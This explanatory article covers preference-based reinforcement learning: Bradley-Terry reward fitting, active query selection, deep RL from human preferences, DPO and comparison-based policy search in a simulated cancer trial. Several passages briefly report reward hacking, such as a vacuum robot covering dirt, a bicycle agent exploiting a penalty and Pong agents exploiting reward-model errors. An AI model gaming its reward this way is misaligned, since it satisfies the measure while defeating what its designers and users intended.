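# Preference-based reinforcement learning: fitting a reward to comparisons or optimising from the comparisons directly

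## Learning from comparisons: the terms and the two routes

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a program from judgements of which of two behaviours is better. It grew out of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the program learns from numerical scores. Researchers first tried it on robots and simulated control problems, and developers of language models now use it to shape how those models answer. There are two ways to train on the comparisons. One is to fit a numerical reward to them and then train the program to maximise that reward. The other is to improve the program's behaviour directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

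### What a reinforcement learner does

At each step, the program, or agent, observes a state, takes an action and arrives in a new state, which depends partly on chance. A standard exercise is to balance a pole on a moving cart. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011) uses a version in which the state is the pole's angle and angular velocity, and the basic actions are a push to the left, a push to the right or no push.

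The agent's policy is the rule, often a neural network, by which it chooses actions. For each state, the policy may select one action or assign probabilities to several. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one run. The same terms apply to language models, where the policy is the model itself, each action adds a word or part of a word to the text so far, and a trajectory is one complete answer.

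In ordinary reinforcement learning the agent also receives a reward, a single number, as it acts. The sum of the rewards along a trajectory is the return. Cheng and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for each time step that the pole stayed above the horizontal, so a run of 1,000 good steps had a return of 1,000. Many treatments, including the textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* by Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), also shrink later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1, so early rewards count for more. Either way, the agent learns by trial and error. It runs its policy, observes the rewards, and changes the policy to increase the average return.

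### Why people compare instead of scoring

Writing a reward function is harder than the pole example suggests. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) attributes this to four problems. One is reward hacking, where the agent earns the reward without doing the job. The survey's example is a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera sees no dirt, and so may cover the dirt up. Another is that designers use rewards to guide the learner as well as to state the goal, and the two purposes can conflict. Wirth's dissertation, *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2017), shows this with a simulated bicycle that the agent must keep upright for 500 steps. A reward of 1 per upright step states the goal exactly. A penalty for leaning seemed to suit the learner better, but it allowed the agent to throw the bicycle over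 at once and take a single penalty, which may be smaller than the total of many small ones over a long ride.

The remaining two problems concern values that nobody knows how to set. Some outcomes, such as a patient's death, seem to call for an infinitely negative reward, which the usual algorithms can't handle. Designers therefore pick a finite number. Cheng and colleagues cite a cancer treatment study that used −60. As Wirth observes, any such number fixes how many cured patients would justify one death. A designer with several aims, such as a smaller tumour and milder side effects, also has to decide how to weigh them against each other before knowing what behaviour the weights will produce.

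People who cannot supply these numbers can often still say which of two outcomes they prefer. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a corner kick in football, which is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, though it is hard to say by how much. It also cites annotated chess games, in which commentators mark moves with symbols running from "blunder" to "excellent move". The symbols have a clear order, but nobody can convert them into percentages of games won. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) makes the same case for robot arms and cars, where people struggle both to demonstrate the motion they want and to say how much reward a motion should get.

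Comparisons are convenient, but a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. A judgement about a whole trajectory also does not show which of its many actions made the difference, which is known as the temporal credit assignment problem. Asking people to compare single actions would avoid this problem, but the judge would then have to foresee where each action leads. Wirth and colleagues consider whole trajectories the least demanding thing to compare because the judge can look at the result. The two trajectories should begin in the same state, since otherwise the better one may only have had the better start. With language models this condition is easy to meet because the judge reads two answers to the same prompt.

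### Ordinal information, cardinal information and the Bradley-Terry model

Ordinal information shows which of two things is better, and cardinal information also shows by how much. In a race, the finishing order is ordinal and the finishing times are cardinal.

A comparison is ordinal, but an agent that maximises average return needs cardinal information. Suppose a person prefers trajectory A to B and B to C. Returns of 10, 9 and 0 fit that order, and so do returns of 10, 1 and 0. Suppose also that the agent must choose between a policy that always produces B and one that produces A or C with equal probability. The second policy has an average return of 5 in both cases, so the agent should choose the first policy if B's return is 9 and the second if it is 1.

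Most methods that get from comparisons to numbers use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each option has a hidden reward *r*, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends on the gap between the two rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The right-hand side applies the logistic function, which researchers often write as σ, to the gap. If the gap is 0, the model gives a 50% chance that the person picks A. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives more than 99%. Only the gap matters, so rewards of 3 and 2 make the same prediction as rewards of 103 and 102. The model also allows for error and disagreement. With a gap of 1, it predicts that the person will choose the lower-reward option 27% of the time.

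Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to infer reward gaps from people's choices. If judges prefer A to B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best estimate of the gap is about 1. In practice people see most pairs only once, so the fitting program adjusts a single reward function to make all the recorded answers together as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty of −log σ(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)). The penalty is about 0.13 when the reward function puts the winner ahead by 2, and about 2.13 when it puts the loser ahead by 2, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the fit.

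Fitting a reward to comparisons turns ordinal answers into cardinal numbers. It uses an assumed curve to convert how consistently people choose one option over another into the size of the gap between the two options' rewards. This gap need not match how much better the preferred option is, because everyone may agree about a trivial improvement.

### The first methods, 2011 and 2012

Cheng and colleagues (2011) trained a program to rank the actions available in each state. For every pair of actions, it learned a separate model of which was better, and the models then voted. In their two tests, balancing and driving a car out of a steep valley, the comparisons came from a simulator rather than a person. The simulator tried each action many times, and the program recorded a comparison whenever one action's average return was significantly higher than another's. Their method could learn from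 any pair with a clear difference, even two poor actions, while the older method they started from learned only from states with one clear winner. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, used a human expert's rankings instead. A robot demonstrated a policy, the expert ranked it against earlier ones, the program fitted an estimate of each policy's return to those rankings, and the robot used the estimate to find a new policy to demonstrate. They wanted this to work with between a few dozen and a couple of hundred rankings. A year later, Fürnkranz and colleagues extended the work of Cheng's group into a general framework that needs only an order over trajectories, which can be partial, with some pairs left unranked. Because an order gives no numerical returns to average, they proposed that one policy beats another if, for any given trajectory, it is at least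 as likely as the other policy to produce one at least as good.

### What a program can learn from comparisons

In their survey, Wirth and colleagues sort the methods by whether the program learns a policy, a preference model or a utility function.

The program learns a policy by searching for behaviour that agrees with the judgements. A 2012 method by Wilson and colleagues treats a policy as more plausible when its trajectories are closer to the ones people preferred and further from the ones they rejected. This needs a sensible measure of distance between trajectories, which is hard to find in many problems.

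Given a state and two actions, a preference model predicts which action the judge would choose. The agent then takes the action that wins most of these predicted comparisons. Cheng and Fürnkranz used this approach in their early work.

A utility function gives each trajectory a number, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest average utility. Akrour's estimate of policy returns is an early example. Wirth and colleagues avoid calling this function a "reward" because it need not match what the judge has in mind, as long as the same policy is best under both. Later work still mostly calls it a reward model.

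The survey calls policy learning direct and groups methods that learn a preference model or a utility function as "surrogate-based", since they learn a stand-in for the judge before deriving a policy. However, a preference model need not score trajectories on a reward scale, so if methods are grouped by whether they need a numerical reward, it is closer to the direct methods than to utility functions.

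### The two routes

Reward reconstruction, the route through a fitted reward, usually goes as follows:

1. The current policy produces pairs of trajectories, and people say which of each pair is better.
2. A program fits a reward function to the answers, usually with the Bradley-Terry model.
3. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the fitted reward.
4. If the budget allows, the new policy produces new pairs and the cycle starts again.

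Some versions select which pairs people compare. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes an early form of the method in which the program keeps several reward models and asks people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most.

A direct method begins with the same kind of comparisons but uses them differently:

1. People compare trajectories, either freshly produced or from a stored collection.
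2. The program changes the policy to favour the behaviour that won. It may rank whole policies by how often their trajectories win, or it may make a preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.
3. The program repeats the update, with new comparisons if the method calls for them.

*RoDiF* (2026), a paper on robot control, calls the two routes "reward-based" and "reward-free". The second label is a little too strong. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best-known direct method for language models, has no separate reward model, but *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives it from the Bradley-Terry model, and the trained policy carries an implicit reward. A method can therefore drop the reward model and still assume that a reward lies behind people's choices.

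Citations also sometimes group the two routes together. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) cites Busa-Fekete and Sadigh together as earlier work on the mismatch between ordinal judgements and cardinal training. It then remarks that most such methods reconstruct a reward, which brings back scale sensitivity, a dependence on the size of reward differences as well as their order. Rafailov and colleagues list both among methods that generally estimate a hidden score first. That description fits Sadigh and colleagues, who learn a reward function from comparisons, but not *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, 2014), whose algorithm selects among policies using only pairwise comparisons of their trajectories. The survey by Wirth and colleagues accordingly classifies it as direct policy learning.

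Preference training for language models adds a reference policy, usually the model before that training, and a KL penalty. The penalty grows as the trained policy's probabilities move away from those of the reference policy, and its weight is called β. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the fitted reward is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

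### Where the routes part

Much of the dispute is about the margin, the difference between the rewards fitted to two answers. Choi and colleagues hold that a reward model often ranks two answers correctly but gives a biased estimate of the margin. An algorithm that trains on the margins would then be partly training on error, though ignoring them would discard any information they contain about how strongly people feel.

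Researchers also disagree about the goal. The policy with the highest average reward may not be the one that wins most often in head-to-head comparisons. Preferences can be intransitive: A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. Buffet and colleagues note that such cycles leave no well-defined best policy if the policy that wins more often counts as better. A reward function cannot represent a cycle because it gives each option a single number, and numbers have a consistent order. Fitting a reward therefore assumes that preferences contain no cycles.

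A fitted reward can score new trajectories without further questions to the expert, which is a large advantage when human judgements are scarce, but Wirth and colleagues warn that errors in the estimated reward can carry over into the policy. Direct methods skip that estimate, and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) argues that they avoid the optimisation difficulties of reinforcement learning. It is less clear whether they also avoid over-optimisation, where training pushes the policy towards behaviour that the reward model overrates. Rafailov and colleagues left open what form this would take in DPO, and wondered whether a slight drop in performance in one of their own experiments was already a case of it.

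## The case for fitting a reward first

Fitting a reward first helps when human judgements are scarce. A reinforcement learner may need thousands of hours of experience, far more than people can watch and judge, but a reward fitted to a few hundred human comparisons can score behaviour that nobody has compared. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play video games and control simulated robots while people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

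A separate reward has other uses too. While fitting it, the program can use the remaining uncertainty about the reward to choose the next question for the person. Afterwards, the reward can train a different policy or be used in a different environment, and people can examine it apart from any policy. Robotics researchers developed much of this case. Jain and colleagues (2013) taught robot arms by having users make small improvements to the motions the robot proposed. Sadigh and colleagues (2017) asked users only for comparisons and had the program design the questions.

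### A reward made of weighted features

Their method begins with features, which are numbers that each summarise one aspect of a whole trajectory. For a car these might be its speed and its distance from other cars. The designer chooses the features, and the program has to learn how much weight the person gives to each. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, set the method out in full. The reward of a trajectory ξ is the weighted sum of its features φ:

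$$R(\xi) = w_1\phi_1(\xi) + w_2\phi_2(\xi) + \dots$$

The Bradley-Terry model converts this reward into the probability that the person prefers trajectory A to B. This probability depends only on the differences between the two trajectories' features, so if A and B are equally fast, the person's answer carries no information about the weight on speed.

Multiplying all the weights by ten does not change which trajectory in a pair is better, so comparisons do not settle the weights' overall size. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore consider only weight vectors with a Euclidean length of at most 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, longer vectors predict more consistent answers, so this limit also caps how consistent the predicted answers can be.

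The program keeps a probability distribution over all possible vectors and updates it after each answer by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each vector's probability by the probability of that answer under that vector, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. A computer cannot do this for infinitely many vectors, so Bıyık and Sadigh used 1,000 samples from the distribution.

### One answer, worked through

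Suppose a car's reward has two features, speed and distance from the nearest car, and only four weight vectors are possible, each with a probability of 0.25. Trajectory A scores 3 for speed and 1 for distance, while trajectory B scores 1 and 3. The person prefers A.

| Weight on speed | Weight on distance | Reward of A minus reward of B | Predicted chance of choosing A | Probability after the answer |
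|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The answer makes the first two vectors more likely and the last two less so. It does not rule any of them out, since a person who cares only about distance could still have chosen A by mistake. The average weight on speed rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and the average weight on distance falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

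The program can use these averages to score a trajectory the person has never seen. One with a speed of 2 and a distance of 2.5 gets 0.8 × 2 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 2.6, which puts it below A, at 2.8, and above B, at 2.0. The program could rank all three trajectories from one comparison only because the designer had assumed that speed and distance are all that matter and that their effects add together.

### Choosing the next question

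Asking whether someone prefers a car that is both faster and further from traffic is of little use, because most people would say yes. Sadigh and colleagues choose more useful questions by volume removal, where "volume" means the total of the probabilities after the multiplication step and before the rescaling. For each possible question, the program works out how much of the total each answer would remove and takes the smaller amount. It looks for the question where this smaller amount is largest, so that the question should be useful whichever way the person answers.

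In the example, the chances of choosing A average 0.5, so either answer removes half of the volume and the question scores 0.5. If A instead beat B by 2 on both speed and distance, all four vectors would make A the likelier choice, with an average chance of 0.91. The answer A would then remove only 9% of the volume, so the question would score 0.09.

The program can build the pair of trajectories itself, instead of picking recorded ones, by choosing the starting state, the movements of the other cars and the two sequences of controls. In driving simulations, Sadigh and colleagues found that this reached the right reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not build them. They also proved, and Bıyık and Sadigh restate, that picking the best question one at a time removes at least 1 − ε of the volume that the best possible strategy would remove, if the program can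 ask ln(1/ε) times as many questions. To guarantee 95%, it needs about three times as many.

Building each question takes time, though, and the person has to wait. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore produced questions in batches of ten. They sampled 500,000 pairs in advance and, for each batch, took the 200 with the highest scores, many of them nearly identical. The most elaborate of their four methods for cutting the 200 to ten repeatedly found the two most similar questions and dropped the less informative one. The guarantee becomes ten times weaker because the proof allows for nine questions in each batch adding nothing.

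Real users needed to answer more questions than the small example might suggest, but not thousands. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), ten people each answered 150 questions about a simulated car and 150 about a robot that tosses objects. About 70 answers were enough for the car to drive safely and sensibly. The tossing rewards differed between users because they preferred different targets. Randomly chosen questions did poorly because many were redundant.

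### A flaw in volume removal

A question can score well on volume removal and still be too hard for most people to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely to be right. To split the range in half, the robot asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which few people could tell apart.

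Bıyık and colleagues also proved that showing the person the same trajectory twice achieves the highest possible score. Every weight vector gives each answer a chance of 0.5, so either answer halves every number in the distribution and "removes" half of the volume. After rescaling, the distribution is unchanged and the program has learned nothing. The earlier bound doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the volume removed and not what the program learns. They think volume removal had worked in practice because the search usually failed to find the best-scoring question and stopped at a more useful one.

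Their remedy is to maximise information gain instead. This is the program's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the person's weights:

$$\text{information gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\left[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\right]$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is high when the program cannot predict the answer. The second is high when the person would hesitate, whatever their weights, and it counts against the question. With the four weight vectors from the example, each still at 0.25, the two methods score possible questions as follows:

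| Question | A minus B, speed | A minus B, distance | Volume removal score | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical trajectories | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Mild trade-off | 2 | −2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Sharp trade-off | 6 | −6 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| A better on both | 2 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Volume removal does not distinguish between the first three questions. Information gain is highest for the sharp trade-off, where people with different weights would give different answers and most would answer confidently. The two measures take about the same amount of computation.

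Bıyık and colleagues first compared information gain and volume removal using simulated users, drawing 100 random sets of weights for each of four tasks. Information gain found the right weights with fewer questions in all four. Adding an "about equal" option helped volume removal, because identical trajectories no longer get the highest score, but information gain still needed fewer questions. The simulated users chose according to the same formula that the program assumed, which favours any method built on that formula.

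The tests with people are therefore more persuasive. Fifteen participants judged simulated driving and tossing, and twelve judged a real robot arm. Each answered 30 questions, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. Volume removal produced several pairs that people could not tell apart. After the two simulated tasks, participants compared a trajectory optimised for each learned reward and significantly preferred the one from information gain. The researchers had asked everyone to rank the features beforehand to encourage consistent answers, so users without that preparation might answer less consistently.

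Information gain can also be used to decide when to stop asking questions. If the designer assigns each question a penalty, such as one based on the time it takes to answer, the program can stop when the penalty outweighs the information gain for every remaining question. A method without a distribution over rewards would need another way to estimate whether a question is worth asking.

### From chosen features to neural networks

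All of this relies on a designer who can list the right features, which is hard for a video game where the agent sees only the screen. In the same year that Sadigh's group published, Christiano and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that learns the features itself.

Their system runs the stages of reward reconstruction at the same time. People watch pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and mark one as better, call the two equal, or say that they cannot compare them. The network assigns a reward to each time step, and the Bradley-Terry model uses the total for each clip. The researchers adjusted the model to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes get even obvious choices wrong. They also rescaled the fitted rewards to a standard average and spread.

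The system learned even though the two clips in a pair generally began in different states. Short clips made credit assignment easier, since each judgement covered only a second or two of behaviour. Comparing clips worked much better than comparing single frames, and people needed only three to five seconds per comparison.

The researchers chose tasks that already had a reward, hid it from the agent, and used it only to measure the results. With 700 human comparisons, the agent performed nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated judge, it did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers suggest that the fitted reward may have been easier to learn from because it also credited behaviour that usually leads up to a reward.

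The results were more mixed on seven Atari games, where people made 5,500 comparisons. The agent learned a good deal in most of the games. In the driving game Enduro it beat the standard algorithm trained on the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Qbert it never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because the short clips were confusing. A set of human answers was often about as useful as a set from the simulated judge that was 40% smaller. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, and on two of the robotics tasks one of the researchers gave the feedback, so small differences mean little.

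The stronger evidence comes from tasks for which nobody had a reward function. The researchers' simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. For the Atari games, 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing about $25, so human judgement was no longer far more expensive than computing.

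The system chose which clips to have compared by measuring how much three reward networks disagreed about them. The researchers called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking clips at random. The results are therefore good evidence that a fitted reward can help a system learn more from a small number of judgements, but not that it helps much in choosing which judgements to collect.

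They also found that collecting comparisons only at the start of training was not enough. In Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played the same rally endlessly. As an agent's behaviour changes during training, it moves away from the behaviour people judged. The fitted reward then becomes less reliable, and the agent may exploit its errors.

### Learning only what affects behaviour

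A weakness of information gain is that it treats every weight as equally worth learning. Some weights may matter for only a few trajectories, and many different sets of weights lead to the same behaviour, so a program that tries to learn them all precisely will ask questions whose answers don't affect its behaviour. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, instead seek the reward only up to equivalent behaviour. The program need not distinguish between two rewards that, for example, rank all of the relevant trajectories alike.

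The designer first chooses a measure of how similar two rewards are in practice, such as how well each reward predicts the choices of a person who has the other. For each possible question, the program calculates how similar, on average, the rewards that remain plausible after the answer would be to each other. It then asks the question with the highest average similarity. Information gain is a special case of this approach.

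The measure can use trajectories from the place where the reward will eventually serve, even if people judge trajectories from somewhere else. This matters for the claim that a reward can move to a new environment. Ellis and colleagues tested it in three ways:

- In an artificial task with 15 features, ten of the features followed a different distribution in the new environment.
- In a simulated feeding task, the program asked about one model of robot arm to learn where a patient wanted the spoon, and the reward then had to suit another model.
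- In a text task, the program learned a reward for writing quality from comments on a Reddit forum about veterinary questions, and the researchers tested it on a forum about philosophy.

The new method beat information gain in all three, by up to 85%, but simulated judges gave all the answers, and about 95% of those answers matched the true reward. The researchers measured how close the fitted reward came to the true one. Their results show that well-chosen questions can produce a reward that transfers, but not how much better a robot or language model would behave after training on it. The method also needs a probability distribution over rewards, and Ellis and colleagues left its extension to large neural networks for future work.

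A reward can be measured on its own only because it is separate from the policy. When an agent behaves badly, its reward may be wrong, or training may have failed to find good behaviour under a sound reward. Ellis and colleagues point out that judging a reward by the policy it produces mixes up these two causes, while comparing reward functions directly avoids this. If the reward is a weighted sum, a person can also read the weights and object, for example, that a car's reward gives too little importance to distance. People can't interpret a neural network's weights this way, so they have to test the reward on examples.

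The theory behind the choice of questions is less certain. Bıyık and colleagues gave a guarantee for information gain much like the one for volume removal. Five years later, Ellis and colleagues, including Bıyık, wrote that information gain had no known theoretical guarantee. Information gain did better than volume removal in the experiments, but they do not show how close it comes to the best possible set of questions.

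Researchers have since applied the same ideas to language models. *Active Preference-based Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (2024) uses Bayesian updates to learn what a user wants from a model's answers. It chooses its questions so that it can ask fewer, and includes a parameter for mistaken replies from the user. Fitting a reward is no longer the only approach that can choose its questions. *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers have also developed ways to choose comparisons for DPO, a direct method.

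## The case for ranking policies by comparisons alone

Fitting a reward puts everything a person cares about on one numerical scale, and some things do not seem to belong on it. Busa-Fekete and colleagues argue this with a simulated cancer trial in which a policy sets each patient's monthly drug dose. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but adds toxicity, and both a large tumour and high toxicity make death more likely. The reward gave 15 points for each month without a tumour. It added 5 points if toxicity had risen by less than half a unit and subtracted 5 if it had risen by more, and it scored tumour size the same way. A death scored the −60 that Cheng's group had cited, so four tumour-free months would cancel it out.

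Busa-Fekete and colleagues regard these numbers as quite arbitrary. Fitting the number to people's choices would not determine its value either. If judges prefer survival to death every time, the Bradley-Terry model always fits their choices better with a larger gap between the two values, so no finite number is best.

They therefore replaced the reward with a rule for comparing two patients' trajectories:

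- If one patient survives and the other dies, the survivor's trajectory is better.
- If both die, neither trajectory is better.
- If both survive, one trajectory is better only if it is at least as good on both peak toxicity and final tumour size, and strictly better on one of them.

The rule leaves a pair unranked when one patient had lower toxicity and the other had a smaller tumour, so no one has to set a weight for toxicity against tumour size. The rule ran inside the simulation, so no doctor or patient made any of the comparisons.

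### A search that needs only a ranking

Busa-Fekete and colleagues started from an existing method, evolutionary direct policy search, which improves a policy by trial and selection. In the cancer trial it worked as follows:

1. The program generates seven candidate policies by making random changes around its current best guess.
2. It runs the candidates and ranks them.
3. It keeps the best three, moves its guess towards them and starts again.

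The search uses the order of the candidates but not how far apart they are. The original method calculated average returns only to obtain that order, so comparisons can replace the returns without changing the rest of the search.

The program must still turn comparisons of trajectories into a ranking of policies, each of which can produce many different trajectories. Busa-Fekete and colleagues say that policy X beats policy Y if a random trajectory from X is more likely to be better than one from Y than to be worse.

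Wins of this kind can form a cycle even when the judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose a judge ranks nine trajectories from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and policies A, B and C each produce three of them with equal probability. Policy D always produces a trajectory worse than all nine.

| Policy | Ranks of its trajectories | Policies it beats | Number beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | B, D | 2 |
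| B | 1, 6, 8 | C, D | 2 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | A, D | 2 |
| D | below 1 | none | 0 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of the nine possible pairings. No ranking of A, B and C is consistent with all three results.

Elections can produce the same kind of circle, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues borrow their solution, the Copeland relation, from voting theory. It ranks each policy by how many of the others it beats. Here it ties A, B and C for first and puts D last. Adding or removing a policy can change the order of the rest.

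The Smith set is the smallest group of candidates whose members each beat everyone outside the group. In the example it is A, B and C. If one policy beats all the others, it is the only member. The Copeland relation always places the Smith set first. With seven candidates and a Smith set of three, each member beats at least the four outsiders, while an outsider can beat at most the three other outsiders. (Busa-Fekete and colleagues also proved that, under certain continuity conditions, some random mixture of policies is unbeaten, which is an equilibrium in the sense of game theory.)

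### Racing until the ranking is sure enough

The true win rates are unknown, so the program estimates them from trajectories. Running every policy a fixed number of times would waste trajectories on obviously weak policies. A racing algorithm instead runs all the candidates side by side and stops running each one once it is clear whether it is among the best three.

In each round, every policy still in the race produces one more trajectory. The program updates the share of comparisons that each policy has won against each rival, counting an unranked pair as half a win for both. It then puts a confidence interval around each share. After *n* trajectories from each policy, the interval extends this far on either side:

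$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2K^2 n_{\max}}{\delta}}$$

*K* is the number of candidates, *n*<sub>max</sub> is the most trajectories any one policy may produce, and δ is the accepted chance of a wrong selection. A contest is settled when its interval lies entirely above or below 50%.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove a guarantee for this race. With probability at least 1 − δ, the selected policies include the whole Smith set if it fits among the available places. If the Smith set is too large, every selected policy belongs to it. The guarantee requires that no true win rate is exactly 50% and that each policy can produce enough trajectories. Their theorem gives the number needed for policy *i* as

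$$n_i = \left\lceil \frac{1}{4\Delta_i^2}\ln\frac{2K^2 n_{\max}}{\delta} \right\rceil$$

where Δ<sub>i</sub> is the distance from 50% of the policy's closest contest. The cancer trial had seven candidates, a limit that never rose above 100 trajectories, and a δ of 0.2. The logarithm is then about 10.8. If the closest contest has a win rate of 70%, Δ is 0.2 and the policy needs 68 trajectories. At 60%, Δ is 0.1 and it needs 270, which is above the limit, so the guarantee lapses.

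The published formula also seems to underestimate how many trajectories are needed. After 68 trajectories, the algorithm's interval around an observed win rate of 70% runs from about 42% to 98%, so it can't yet pick a winner. The whole interval is above 50% only after 135 trajectories, or 540 if the observed win rate is 60%. With a limit of 100 trajectories, the algorithm can pick a winner only when the observed win rate is above about 73%.

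This matters most late in the search, when the candidates have become similar and their win rates are close to 50%. A later generation can correct a wrong selection, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues suggest that a less certain race might be more efficient overall. But their proof covers one generation at a time, and they left open whether the whole search converges on a good policy.

### The racing test and the simulated patients

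They first tested the race on artificial data, where the program had to find the best five of ten random quantities. They compared it with the standard race, which estimates averages from numerical values, at ten levels of difficulty with 1,000 repetitions each. The two races had the same correct answer because the quantities with higher averages also won more often. Although the comparison race ignores the sizes of the values, it needed significantly fewer samples and was at least as accurate in most cases. Refining how both races handle their confidence intervals reduced the number of samples further, though the standard race gained more from this.

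For the cancer trial, each policy was a formula with two adjustable numbers that turned tumour size and toxicity into a dose. The researchers compared their method with the same evolutionary search using the −60 reward, with SARSA (a standard reward-based algorithm), with the earlier comparison method of Fürnkranz's group, and with random and constant doses. Each learning method trained on 10,000 episodes of six months' treatment. They then tested the resulting policy on 300 virtual patients and repeated the whole process 100 times.

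In the first simulation, the plotted survival rates stayed below 20% under every policy. This left the comparison methods with little to learn from, because the rule does not rank two patients who both die. With a death rate of 80%, at least 64% of pairs are unranked for this reason. Even so, both comparison methods kept more patients alive than the reward-based methods during the first 4,000 episodes. No other method achieved both lower toxicity and smaller tumours than the new method. SARSA learned fastest and reached about the same total reward as the other methods.

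Busa-Fekete and colleagues then made the simulated disease less deadly. Both comparison methods now had better survival rates than all the other methods, but their total reward was no better than that of random or constant doses. They take this as a sign that the reward did not reflect the real objective.

An earlier workshop paper gives death rates as numbers. Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, in *Preference-based Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, used 5,000 training episodes and added noise to the policy's readings of the patient's state:

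| Method | Deaths within 6 months | Deaths within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search with comparisons | 20.9% | 71.1% |
| Earlier comparison method | 25.9% | 69.5% |
| Evolutionary search with the reward | 28.3% | 72.4% |
| SARSA | 33.7% | 75.5% |
| Random doses | 35.5% | 78.5% |

The two evolutionary searches give the clearest contrast because they differ mainly in what they use to rank candidates. Ranking by comparisons reduced deaths by about seven percentage points over six months, but by only about one point over twelve.

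These results show that a hand-picked number can lead a learner away from what its designers want. They are weaker evidence against rewards in general. The comparison rule puts survival first, so the methods that used it were pursuing a different goal from the others, and a penalty of −600 might have had a similar effect. None of the competing methods fitted a reward to the comparisons, so the experiments don't test that approach against optimising from the comparisons directly.

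Counting wins does not completely avoid weighing death against other outcomes, either. If one treatment kills nobody and another kills 10% of patients but gives the rest slightly smaller tumours and slightly lower toxicity, the second wins 90% of the comparisons and ranks higher. The rule gives survival absolute priority when it compares two patients, but a win due to survival counts no more towards a policy's ranking than a win due to a slightly smaller tumour.

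### The number of comparisons

One objection is that the race requires far more comparisons than a person could make. To estimate a win rate, the program compares every trajectory from one policy with every trajectory from the other. With 68 trajectories each, that is 4,624 comparisons for one pair of policies and about 97,000 for all 21 pairs, in a single generation. Many of these comparisons are redundant, and the same confidence bound would hold if the program matched each trajectory with only one from each rival policy. That would still take 1,428 comparisons per generation, about twice as many as Christiano's group used to train a simulated robot from start to finish.

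Busa-Fekete and colleagues accept that comparisons from a human expert or a slow simulator can take a lot of time or money. They propose training a model on the judge's earlier answers and using it for some of the later comparisons. This makes the method less appealing, since the program again relies on a fitted model that may be wrong about unfamiliar behaviour. However, it can be a preference model, which need not put death, toxicity and tumour size on a common scale.

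Language models can now supply the comparisons, but this brings its own problems. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft to land on the left half of a pad, which the task's usual reward does not require. A language model ranked the flights from written descriptions. In the first attempt, every flight crashed throughout training. The descriptions left out speed and leg contact, so the language model could not distinguish a near-landing from a high-speed impact. After Yu added these details, all five training runs learned to favour the left side, but only 27% of flights ended in a landing, compared with 92% when the comparisons came from the true objective. The language model did little better than guessing when it compared crashes of similar quality, and such pairs are common early in training.

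### Estimating a direction from votes

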